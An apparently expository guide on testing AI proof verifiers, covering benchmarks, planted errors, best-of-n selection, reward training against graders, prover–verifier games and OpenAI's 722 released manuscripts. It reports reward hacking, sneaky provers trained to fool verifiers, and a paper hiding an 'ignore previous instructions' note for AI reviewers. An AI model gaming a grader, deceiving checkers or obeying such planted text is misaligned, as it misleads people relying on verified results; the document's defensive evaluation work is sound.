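A paired test checks whether a verifier tracks truth by comparing its verdicts on two texts that differ in only one respect. The verdict should change when an error is planted in a correct proof, but not when the proof is clumsily reworded or when its named author changes from a famous mathematician to a first-year student.

Ordinary test sets often can't separate the effects of validity and style, because the models that make fewer mistakes may also write better. Suppose two verifiers accept these shares of four kinds of proof:

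| | Polished, valid | Clumsy, valid | Polished, invalid | Clumsy, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 95% | 93% | 12% | 10% |
| Verifier B | 95% | 60% | 55% | 15% |

In the paired tests, changing only the style moves A's acceptance rate by 2 points and B's by 35 to 40, while changing only the validity moves A's by 83 points and B's by 40 to 45. B would accept more than half of the invalid proofs from a model that writes well. This weakness barely shows in balanced accuracy if 90% of the valid proofs in a test set are polished and 90% of the invalid ones are clumsy. A then scores 92% and B 86%, so B looks slightly worse but usable. If the graders who labelled the set also favoured polished proofs, B could even agree with them more often than A does.

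A developer should count a validity pair as passed only if the verifier judges both proofs correctly. A verifier that accepts everything is right on half of the proofs but passes no pairs, and random guessing passes a quarter of them.

Style pairs need a baseline because a verifier can change its verdict at random, as the small models that Naik and colleagues tested often did. The developer should also run the verifier twice on identical texts and, for the style pairs, check whether verdict changes tend to favour the polished version. If style had no effect, changes for and against that version would be about equally common. If 17 out of 20 changes favour it, style is probably having an effect, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.3% of the time.

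Editing can also leave traces, so if only the invalid proofs have been edited, a verifier might learn to reject edited text. The developer can prevent this by making harmless edits to the valid proofs too, such as writing 4(k² + k) + 1 instead of 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

### Proofs of false statements

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) contains 504 false statements built from 2025 competition problems. GPT-5-mini used the correct solution to each problem to turn it into a plausible but demonstrably false claim. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then improved the wording and discarded claims that were meaningless or too obviously false.

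One original problem is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version is to prove that it has none. Other alterations give a wrong numerical answer, require a counterexample that does not exist, or state that the losing player has a winning strategy. In such cases, the known solution to the original problem shows that the new claim is false, so anyone can label a supposed proof of it incorrect without having to judge a long argument.

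Petrov and colleagues gave the statements to ten models that write proofs. The best, GPT-5, tried to prove the false statement 29.0% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so 70.2% of the time. The rate was much higher on harder problems. On the problems that ask for a proof, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not.

These figures measure only how provers behave, but the failed proofs would make very good test material for a verifier. Their status is known, and they contain unplanted errors of the kind models make when trying to produce a convincing proof.

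One of the experiments did involve judging. Qwen3-235B wrote four responses to each problem and chose one through a knockout tournament that it judged itself. The share of false proofs fell by 8.6%, much less than if the model had always picked a response without a false proof when one was available. It often preferred a false proof to a response in which it had noticed that something was wrong.

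Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it reduced its rate by 34.1%. A similar instruction might help a verifier, but a verifier that refutes the statement can reject the proof without reading it. A test set therefore also needs both flawed and valid proofs of true theorems.

### Planted errors in Olympiad solutions

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in two ways. For each of the 48 solutions they made by hand, they chose a target grade at random, matched the parts of a correct solution to the marking scheme, and put errors into the parts that would lose enough points to reach that grade. More points were deducted for errors in fundamental steps, because later steps depend on them.

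Their automatic method, TROJAN, uses Claude Opus 4.6:

1. The model receives a problem, a correct solution, a marking scheme, a target score for each part of the scheme, and one example made by a person.
2. It closely paraphrases the parts that should earn full marks and plants errors in the others.
3. Under a separate prompt, the same model checks whether the errors match the target scores and suggests revisions.
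4. The model revises the proof until the check approves it twice in a row, for at most five rounds.

Two experts then graded each proof in a sample of 50. Their grade matched the target exactly for 67% of the proofs and was within a point for 83%. The experts never differed from each other by more than a point, so the larger mismatches, about one proof in six, were probably errors in TROJAN's labels of at least two points out of seven. Planting an error therefore does not guarantee a correct label, especially when the label is a grade.

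The automatic errors were also easier to grade. On average, the verifiers' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.07 higher on 48 TROJAN proofs than on the 48 made by hand. The verifiers' results on the two sets correlated at 0.89, so TROJAN may be good enough for comparing verifiers even if it overstates how well they do.

Ospanov and colleagues also used the handmade set to test MABGrader, a grading method based on the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. Here the options are the grades from 0 to 7. A model writes a defence of each grade, and the same model, acting as a judge, repeatedly picks a grade and rates how fair it is. In round t, it picks the grade g with the highest value of

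m_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g),

where m_g is the average rating of that grade so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and N_g is the number of times the judge has rated it. The first term favours grades with good ratings, and the second favours grades that the judge has rarely considered. The constant c sets the balance between them.

Gemini 3 Pro's quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.45 when asked once for a grade to 0.63 after 16 rounds of this method, and Kimi-K2.5's rose from 0.20 to 0.35. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.66, the same as with a simple majority vote and a good prompt. Since the same model writes and judges the defences of the grades, a flaw it fails to detect will not count against a high grade.

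MABGrader also needs a reference solution, because the defences and ratings refer to it. Training on TROJAN proofs seems to create a similar dependence. When Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on them, its kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with a reference solution and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without them. The model apparently learned to compare a proof with a reference much better than it learned to find errors on its own.

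### Finding the first error

A verifier can reject an invalid proof for a bad reason, so a stricter test is to ask it for the first wrong step. If the developer planted the error, they already know which step that is.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, ran this test on real model errors, because planted ones may not resemble them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it was false, was not sufficiently justified or relied on an earlier mistake.

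In the first-error test, a verifier gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the step where the first error occurs. It gets credit for a correct solution if it reports no error.

| Verifier | Whole-solution verdict, balanced accuracy | First error, balanced accuracy | First error, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
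| gpt-oss-20B | 83.9% | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 52.4% | 21.3% |

These models are now old, but the gap between the first two columns of figures is a reason to be cautious about any verifier that developers have tested only on its verdicts. The small model gpt-oss-20B was nearly as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro at judging whole solutions, yet it failed the first-error test more than half the time.

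Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 have almost the same balanced accuracy on first errors but behave very differently. Gemini's two scores are equal, so it was right on about 52% of the flawed solutions and 52% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it was right on about 93% of one group and 12% of the other. The 93% must be for the correct solutions, because Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct. When verifiers labelled every step, GPT-4.1's scores likewise imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

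Using natural errors makes the test partly dependent on graders again, since a person had to decide that each step was wrong. But a disagreement about one step is easier to resolve than one about a whole proof. Naik and colleagues instead had GPT-5 Mini locate the errors in 140 flawed proofs with the help of correct solutions. They inspected only 15 of its annotations, so most of the labels depend on another model's judgement.

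A verifier may find an error in a proof and still accept the proof. When Gonzalez and colleagues let judges write a critique as well as a score, the judges often identified substantial flaws but still gave a passing or overly generous score. A developer should therefore record the verdict and the explanation separately.

### Presentation and reference solutions

Gonzalez and colleagues found at most a weak correlation between how densely a proof uses LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for formulas, and the score an AI judge gives it. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, so LaTeX density accounts for no more than 3% of the variation in either judge's scores. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the correlation was −0.036, which is not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than Miranda suggests in summarising the work as showing that AI judges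 reward "authoritative-looking LaTeX over actual correctness".

This correlation could arise without bias if proofs with more formulas also tended to be better. However, GPT-5.2 Pro agreed most closely with the human experts overall, and its scores did not rise with LaTeX density. This suggests that the other two judges were responding at least partly to appearance. Giving each judge the same proof with more and less elaborate typesetting would settle the question.

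Reference solutions can cause a different bias, because a verifier may mistake a departure from the reference for an error. Gonzalez and colleagues told their human graders to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever approach it took. A study of Euclid's *Elements* shows that AI judges do not always give such proofs full credit.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three language models proved all 465 propositions of the *Elements* without seeing Euclid's proofs. An AI judge then compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation. Many of the proofs took unfamiliar routes. About 40% of the citations in Claude Opus 4.6's proofs were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% in Heath's text. For Proposition 5.18, the two proofs had no citations in common.

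Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,395 proofs in three sets, and the automated checks reported errors in 29. Two of the study's authors, both mathematically trained, reviewed these 29 and found three correct. All three were proofs of Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. Heath's proofs of these propositions cover both squares and cubes, but the version given to the model concerned only squares. The judge had wrongly counted the absence of cubes as a missing case.

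These false rejections were rare, and the judge accepted hundreds of other proofs that took a different approach from Heath's. Its false acceptances were more common. It initially accepted 11 of the 26 proofs with confirmed errors, and only a separate check for contradictions in the geometry exposed them. In these proofs, each step could look sound by itself even though the assumptions about where the points and lines lay contradicted each other. The two reviewers checked only 18 of the accepted proofs, so there may have been more such errors.

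A developer can test for bias towards a reference by running the verifier on the same valid proof with two different reference solutions, which should not change the verdict. For the theorem on even squares, the references could be the full proof and the unfamiliar route.

### Where planted errors fall short

A change that looks like an error can leave a proof valid. Suppose an editing program takes the full proof that the square of any odd number is odd and replaces "which is odd" with "which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8". The new statement is true, because (2k + 1)² = 4k(k + 1) + 1 and either k or k + 1 is even. The proof now skips a step, but every statement in it is true. If the test labels the edited proof invalid, it will wrongly count a false acceptance against a verifier that accepts it.

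The developer can avoid this by keeping a planted error only if the altered step fails in a specific case, such as k = 1 in the squares proof. The step also has to matter to the conclusion, because an error in a passing remark leaves the argument intact and graders may reasonably ignore it.

A model may also be unable to plant the errors that other models overlook. TROJAN keeps a proof only if Claude Opus 4.6 recognises the intended flaws, so flaws that it cannot recognise are unlikely to be included on purpose. Ospanov and colleagues left that model out of their evaluation to avoid favouring it, but other models may miss the same flaws, since language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

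To look for errors of this kind, the developer needs a source that doesn't depend on a model detecting them. Attempted proofs of false statements are one source, because a counterexample to the statement shows that the proof is wrong even if no model can find the faulty step. Mistakes from the history of mathematics are another, but a verifier may recognise a famous one like Kempe's from its training data. People with different specialities can also write flawed proofs.

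It also helps to compare the verifier's results on planted errors with those on a smaller set of natural errors that experts have carefully checked. If it catches 95% of the planted errors but only 60% of the natural ones, the planted errors are too easy to be a good guide to the verifier's performance in practice.

### What zero false acceptances can show

Suppose a verifier rejects every one of 300 invalid proofs. Its true false acceptance rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false acceptances is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

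p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 proofs. Small samples give weaker limits. The 18 accepted proofs that reviewers checked in the Euclid study contained no errors, but if they were a random sample, up to 15% of the proofs in the group they came from could still have been wrong.

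The trials have to be independent. Changing the letters in a flawed proof, for example, does not create a new test of whether the verifier can detect the flaw. If the 300 proofs are ten variants each of 30 basic flaws, and the verifier treats all the variants of a flaw alike, there are effectively only 30 trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

The limit also applies only to a mixture of errors like the one in the test. If the 300 proofs cover five kinds of error equally, there are 60 of each, and the limit for any one kind is about 5%. The test sets no limit for kinds of error it left out. Suppose the tested kinds make up 80% of the invalid proofs the verifier receives in use. Even if it accepts fewer than 1% of those, it could accept all of the other 20%, for an overall false acceptance rate of nearly 21%.

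## What happens when proofs are selected or trained to pass

A verifier can wrongly accept proofs far more often in use than in a test on a fixed set of proofs. The test proofs were not chosen or written to satisfy the verifier, but developers often generate many proofs and keep those it accepts, or train a model to write proofs it accepts. Both practices favour errors that the verifier misses.

### Base rates and repeated attempts

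Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of valid proofs and 2% of invalid ones. If a share π of the proofs it receives are valid, the share of accepted proofs that are valid is

0.95π / (0.95π + 0.02(1 − π)).

| Share of attempts that are valid | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The verifier has the same error rates in every row. On an open problem, a model might write 99 invalid proofs for every valid one, and then two out of three accepted proofs would be wrong. For 98% of accepted proofs to be valid again, the verifier could accept only about one in 5,000 invalid proofs. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing the verifier on about 15,000 invalid proofs with no false acceptances.

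*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions. The team ran one small model, Qwen3-30B, with three prompts and took the majority of five verdicts. With each prompt, the model accepted at least 87% of the valid proofs, but only 18%, 23% and 58% of the proofs it accepted were valid. These figures imply that fewer than one proof in five was valid, and that the strictest prompt accepted at most about 14% of the invalid ones. That prompt would have had an accuracy of about 86% or more on a test set with equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs, even though 42% of the proofs it accepted here were invalid.

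Repeated attempts add to the problem. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a theorem, all of them invalid, and the verifier's mistakes are independent. The probability that at least one attempt passes is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%.

Now suppose that one attempt in 100 is valid, and the developer stops at the first accepted proof. A single attempt gives an accepted valid proof about 1% of the time, an accepted invalid proof 2% of the time, and no accepted proof otherwise. With up to 64 attempts, the developer gets a valid proof 27.6% of the time, an invalid one 57.5% of the time, and none 14.9% of the time. The extra attempts mostly replace "no proof found" with an invalid proof.

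A verifier's mistakes on the same theorem are unlikely to be fully independent. If the 2% false acceptance rate comes entirely from one theorem in ten, where each invalid attempt has a 20% chance of passing, then 64 attempts produce a false acceptance on about 10% of theorems instead of 73%. A test with one attempt per theorem cannot distinguish these cases, so a developer who plans to make 64 attempts per theorem should test with 64 per theorem.

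### Choosing the best of many attempts

When a verifier grades proof attempts, a developer can pick the one with the highest grade. This favours good proofs, but it also favours proofs that the verifier mistakenly graded too high.

Suppose most attempts at a hard problem deserve between 0 and 5 points out of 7, with each grade equally likely, and the verifier grades them correctly. The other 2% are worthless, but the verifier misses their flaws and gives them a 7. The developer always picks the attempt with the highest grade.

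| Number of attempts | Verifier's average grade for the chosen proof | Average grade it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 4.46 | 3.92 |
| 16 | 5.51 | 3.58 |
| 64 | 6.45 | 1.37 |

Choosing the attempt the verifier grades highest out of four gives a better result than taking the first attempt, but choosing from 64 gives a worse one. The verifier's grades rise throughout, so they don't show the decline.

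Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a similar pattern outside mathematics in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large model's ratings in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate those ratings. They then either selected text that the smaller models rated highly or trained a model to write it. With more selection or training, the large model's ratings typically rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' ratings kept rising.

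ProofGrader, the verifier whose grades were within about a point of experts' on average, did well when choosing among 16 attempts. Ma and colleagues report that human experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points out of 7. The choices of a naive verifier that only judged proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and always choosing the proof that the experts rated highest would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the two. It also did better than a knockout tournament, in which a model compares proofs two at a time and the winner goes through.

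The experiment shows that selection can help a lot at this scale, but it does not give ProofGrader's false acceptance rate. According to Mahdavi and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and only 14 problems had any proof worth 6 or more. On the other 15, ProofGrader could at best choose the highest-scoring failed proof. Its total shortfall of about 14 points could come from 14 one-point mistakes or from choosing two worthless proofs over perfect ones. ProofGrader also had the advantage of a reference solution and a marking scheme for every problem.

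A further limit of comparing proofs with each other is that a knockout tournament among 16 invalid proofs still produces a winner, so somebody has to judge whether that proof is valid. A tournament of that size takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120. Mahdavi and colleagues got the best results for a given amount of computing by combining tournaments with separate judgements of each proof.

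Selection also matters when people choose the proofs. For some of the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge in February 2026, OpenAI used human judgement to pick the best of a few attempts to present, and also used ChatGPT for verification. Readers of such a proof need to know how many attempts there were and how the developer chose between them.

### Training a prover on a verifier's verdicts

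Selecting proofs that pass the verifier only chooses among those a model already writes, but training the model to pass changes what it writes, so a rare mistake that the verifier accepts can become common.

Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a deliberately silly verifier that rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts any other proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row. On a set of 292 human-labelled proofs, it was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used three hyphens to separate sections. But a model trained to satisfy this rule would learn to put three hyphens in every proof. The same rule would then accept every invalid proof whose problem doesn't contain "triangle".

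Some human authors have already targeted AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher retracted the paper.

A model in training doesn't have to intend any of this. The LM Provers Team trained *QED-Nano*, a small model that writes Olympiad proofs, by reinforcement learning:

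1. The model writes 16 proofs for one problem.
2. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, grades each proof from 0 to 7 with a marking scheme written by Gemini 3 Pro.
3. An algorithm called GRPO compares each grade with the average of the 16.
4. It adjusts the model so that proofs with above-average grades become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The cycle repeats with other problems.

In the standard version of GRPO, the strength of the adjustment for a proof with grade r is

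(r − average grade) / (standard deviation of the grades).

Suppose all 16 proofs are invalid, but the grader gives one of them a 7 by mistake and the rest a 0. That proof's value is √15, or about 3.9. If the model instead solves a problem half the time, so that eight proofs get a 7 and eight get a 0, each valid proof has a value of only 1. The algorithm therefore reinforces a single false acceptance on a hard problem almost four times as strongly as a valid proof on a problem of medium difficulty.

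The team estimated each problem's difficulty from 128 attempts, also graded by gpt-oss-20b, and removed problems on which no attempt succeeded. Grading mistakes can weaken this filter too. If a grader had a 2% chance of giving full marks to each invalid proof, independently of the others, a problem with 128 invalid attempts would still have a 92% chance of passing the filter.

To choose the grader, the team compared different models, amounts of reasoning and instructions. It found gpt-oss-20b nearly as good as the larger gpt-oss-120b, while the Qwen3 models it tried could not reliably apply every part of a marking scheme. The five grader prompts with different "evaluation ideologies" also matter here, because a prover learns whatever its grader rewards. A prompt that penalises every omitted step could teach it to write out routine algebra, and a lenient one could teach it to leave gaps. A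 comparison made before training cannot show which grader will be most reliable once a model has trained against it. The trained model's scores on two separate benchmarks rose with its reward, which suggests that it learned more than how to get high marks from its grader. This evidence would be weaker if the benchmarks were graded by another language model that tends to miss similar errors.

Training the verifier on human labels may help less than it seems to. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on such labels using one of their prompts, the share of valid proofs among the competition proofs it accepted rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested it on problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions had the right answer. Before training, 60% of the solutions it accepted had the right answer, and after training, 63% did, a change within the range of random variation.

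These figures imply that the verifier accepted about 67% of solutions with right answers and 44% of those with wrong answers before training, and 17% and 10% after. It became much stricter but not much better at telling the two groups apart. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to spot features such as missing justifications. Some of the new rejections may be justified, because a solution with a right answer can still contain bad reasoning. But a solution with a wrong answer is always incorrect, so the roughly 10% that the trained verifier still accepted were mistakes.

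### Checking the verifier's criticisms

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues added a second verifier that rates whether the flaws the first one cites are real and justify the score it gave. The first verifier's reward is its accuracy reward multiplied by this rating, so inventing flaws now lowers its reward.

The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the first verifier's scores stayed the same. However, the second verifier supplied both the ratings and part of the reward, so the increase could partly reflect criticisms fitted to its judgments rather than more accurate criticisms. The method is also better suited to detecting false rejections than false acceptances, because the second verifier has little to check when the first reports no flaws.

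In the last two rounds of training, the two verifiers replaced human annotators. The first examined each new proof many times, and the second checked the flaws it reported. If the second confirmed none of them, the system labelled the proof correct. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. Even so, a proof is labelled correct if its only flaws are ones that both models always miss, and the next verifier learns from that label.

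The prover in this system also assesses its own proofs, and it gets a higher reward when its assessment matches the verifier's score. This rewards it for reporting flaws that the verifier would find. If the verifier is likely to miss a flaw, the prover's best strategy is to give the proof full marks.

### Prover–verifier games

Another approach is to train a verifier against a prover that tries to deceive it. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced this idea in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). A powerful prover is trained to convince a weaker verifier of a particular answer, whether or not that answer is right, and the verifier is trained to find the right answer. Anil and colleagues proved that some versions of this game have stable outcomes in which the verifier can rely on the prover's messages. In experiments on two simple tasks, the verifier still reached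 the right answers when they froze it after training and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school maths problems with known numerical answers. They repeatedly trained three models:

- a verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct
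- a "helpful" prover, to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted
- a "sneaky" prover, to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the sneaky prover's less accurately. Flaws that can fool a model may therefore also fool hurried human graders. Their labels would then be least reliable on the proofs that fool the model, where a developer most needs them.

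Both experiments relied on correct answers that neither player could influence. A proof of a new theorem has no known answer to check it against. If the graders who labeled the verifier's training data miss a certain flaw, a sneaky prover that uses that flaw would count as helpful.

More recent work has mainly developed the game's rules. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) brings several earlier versions into one framework, including some with more than one prover, and tests them on a graph problem and on checking computer code. In some versions of the game, a dishonest prover can break a false argument into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent cannot feasibly find the bad one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computation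 as the dishonest side. This result is theoretical and holds only under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is. *DeepSeekMath-V2* is the closest large-scale application to proofs, but it leaves out the sneaky role, since its prover gets no reward specifically for deceiving the verifier.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Large releases of machine-written proofs combine low base rates with heavy selection. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems in an evaluation, and in October 2026 it released 722 of the resulting manuscripts (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). They form 372 families of related results. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

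Suppose, for illustration, that a model solved 300 of 4,000 problems and wrote invalid proofs for the other 3,700. The verifier with a 2% false acceptance rate would accept 285 valid proofs and 74 invalid ones, so 21% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Picking the most significant results could raise that share, because an invalid proof can reach a major conclusion as easily as a minor one. OpenAI's own checks may have been much better than this verifier.

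Repeated attempts may have played a smaller part. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who logged the checks on the Riemann Hypothesis proof, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can replicate the results. Even with one prompt, an agent can try and discard many arguments during a long run. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

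Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results with a Lean proof and 216 without. By contrast, OpenAI had formalised every argument in its August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Even for formalised results, the prose proof in the manuscript may contain errors.

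How the other results were checked is much less clear. OpenAI said only that they were at different stages of verification and that some might contain errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A company representative told Retraction Watch that the share published without full verification was about 50%, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but that the group said its involvement did not validate the results. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory and found seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified.

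The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts affected by a sign error and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and an outdated citation among the revisions. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, the error had passed whatever checks came before publication.

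On 29 November, Infobae still reported only three withdrawals. This is weak evidence that the remaining manuscripts are sound, because it is unclear how many anyone has read closely. Some are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage". Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

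AI verdicts on the manuscripts do not settle whether the proofs are correct either. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one high-profile result and receiving the verdict "a serious hallucination". Without a Lean proof or an expert's diagnosis of the flaw, nobody can tell whether that rejection was correct.

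A random sample would be more informative than waiting for errors to surface. If experts checked 60 randomly chosen results without Lean proofs and found no serious errors, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the results without Lean proofs had one. The results that already have Lean proofs are a poor substitute because flawed arguments are harder to formalise, so the formalised results are probably sounder than the rest. Sutherland has also called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If OpenAI included the failed attempts, developers could use them to test whether a verifier rejects unsuccessful proofs by the same model.

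### Testing against optimised proofs

A developer who plans to use a verifier to select proofs or train a prover should measure the verifier's false acceptance rate on proofs optimised to pass it, using correctness labels from another source. The verifier's model, prompt and voting rule must stay fixed during the test.

False statements are the easiest place to start because any supposed proof of one is invalid, so no one has to grade it. The developer can generate as many attempts per statement as they would in use and record how often the verifier accepts at least one. They can then train or instruct a prover to get proofs of these statements accepted. If the verifier accepts 2% of ordinary invalid proofs but 40% of those from the trained prover, it could still help screen proofs by people who have never had access to it, but it would be a poor source of reward for training.

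The test also needs optimised proofs of true theorems, with correctness labels from another source, such as experts who don't know the verifier's verdict. The experts need enough time to find the step that fails, because the sneaky prover's solutions misled people in a hurry. Using a second language model instead is risky, even if it comes from another company, because the optimised proofs may contain errors that both models miss.

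A failed attack is stronger evidence that a verifier is hard to fool when more effort went into the attack. If a weak prover fails to fool the verifier in a few hundred attempts, a stronger one might still succeed quickly, so the developer should report which prover they used, how many attempts it made and how long they trained it. If they retrain the verifier on the proofs that fooled it, they need to optimise a new set of proofs against the new version, because the old set can only test whether it still accepts the old tricks.

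## Carrying out a validation from start to finish

A validation estimates how often a verifier is wrong in one particular use. Graders can label many proofs but make mistakes, while stronger checks are more reliable but take too long to apply to every proof. A developer can combine them as follows:

1. State the intended use and the claim to test.
2. Draw a random sample of proofs from that use.
3. Collect the graders' verdicts and the verifier's verdicts separately.
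4. Use a stronger method to audit the proofs on which they disagree and a random share of those on which they agree.
5. Weight each audited proof by the number of proofs it represents.
6. Report both error rates with intervals, along with the proofs that the audit could not settle.

### Stating the claim and drawing the sample

Suppose a developer wants to screen a language model's solutions to university exercises before students see them. The claim to test is that the verifier accepts at most 10% of the invalid solutions. Before collecting data, the developer should write down which model produces the solutions, which prompt and voting rule the verifier uses, and how much a solution may leave out. If the developer will select solutions that pass the verifier, or train the model to produce them, the sample must come from that process too.

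The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends testing the final version of a diagnostic device on the kind of people it is meant for. It warns against spectrum bias, which makes a test look better than it is when a study includes only very healthy and very sick people. Testing a verifier only on polished textbook proofs and obvious nonsense would have the same effect, because it leaves out proofs that are almost correct.

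The FDA guidance also assumes that each patient contributes only one specimen. Ten solutions to one exercise may all contain the same flaw, so the developer should take one solution per exercise or allow for the grouping when calculating intervals.

### Keeping the verdicts and the audit independent

Graders should not see the verifier's verdict or any AI comments on the proof. In the Ramanujan Challenge by Sorani and colleagues, a single person evaluated each part of a submission, paying special attention to issues that AI summaries had flagged. That was reasonable for judging a contest fairly, but in a validation, focusing on flagged issues makes graders more likely to miss errors the models missed.

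The audit needs a method that can overrule both sides, such as a faithful step-by-step translation into Lean or a counterexample to a step that the conclusion depends on. If neither is available, the developer can use prolonged adversarial review, in which one mathematician looks for flaws in the proof and another tries to fill any gaps the first one finds.

Auditors should work through the disagreements and the sampled agreements in one shuffled list, without knowing which are which. They should also have the same time limit for every proof. Otherwise, they will probably look harder for errors in the disputed proofs and find more there.

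The audit method should not share the verifier's weaknesses. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* describes four studies of a test based on PCR, a technique that copies genetic material. When this test disagreed with conventional methods, the studies used other PCR-based tests to decide which result was right, but those tests could be expected to agree with the new one. A second language model is a doubtful auditor for the same reason. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) requires more generally that a reference's errors not correlate with those of the system under test.

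### A worked example

The developer collects 1,000 solutions. The verifier and the graders both accept 480 and both reject 400. Only the verifier accepts another 40, and only the graders accept the remaining 80. Auditors then check all 120 disagreements, along with 48 of the joint acceptances and 40 of the joint rejections.

| Verifier | Graders | Proofs | Audited | Found valid | Found invalid | Estimated valid | Estimated invalid |
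|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accept | 480 | 48 | 46 | 2 | 460 | 20 |
| Rejects | Reject | 400 | 40 | 1 | 39 | 10 | 390 |
| Accepts | Reject | 40 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| Rejects | Accept | 80 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 208 | 102 | 106 | 525 | 475 |

The last two columns come from weighting. If a group contains N proofs, and auditors check m of them and find x invalid, the estimated number of invalid proofs in the group is

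N × x/m.

Each audited agreement therefore represents ten proofs and each disagreement one, so adding up the 208 audited proofs without weights would give the disagreements far too much influence.

The verifier is right on an estimated 460 + 390 + 25 + 50 = 925 proofs, or 92.5%. The graders are right on an estimated 460 + 390 + 15 + 30 = 895, or 89.5%. The verifier and the graders agree on only 88% of proofs, which is lower than the accuracy of either.

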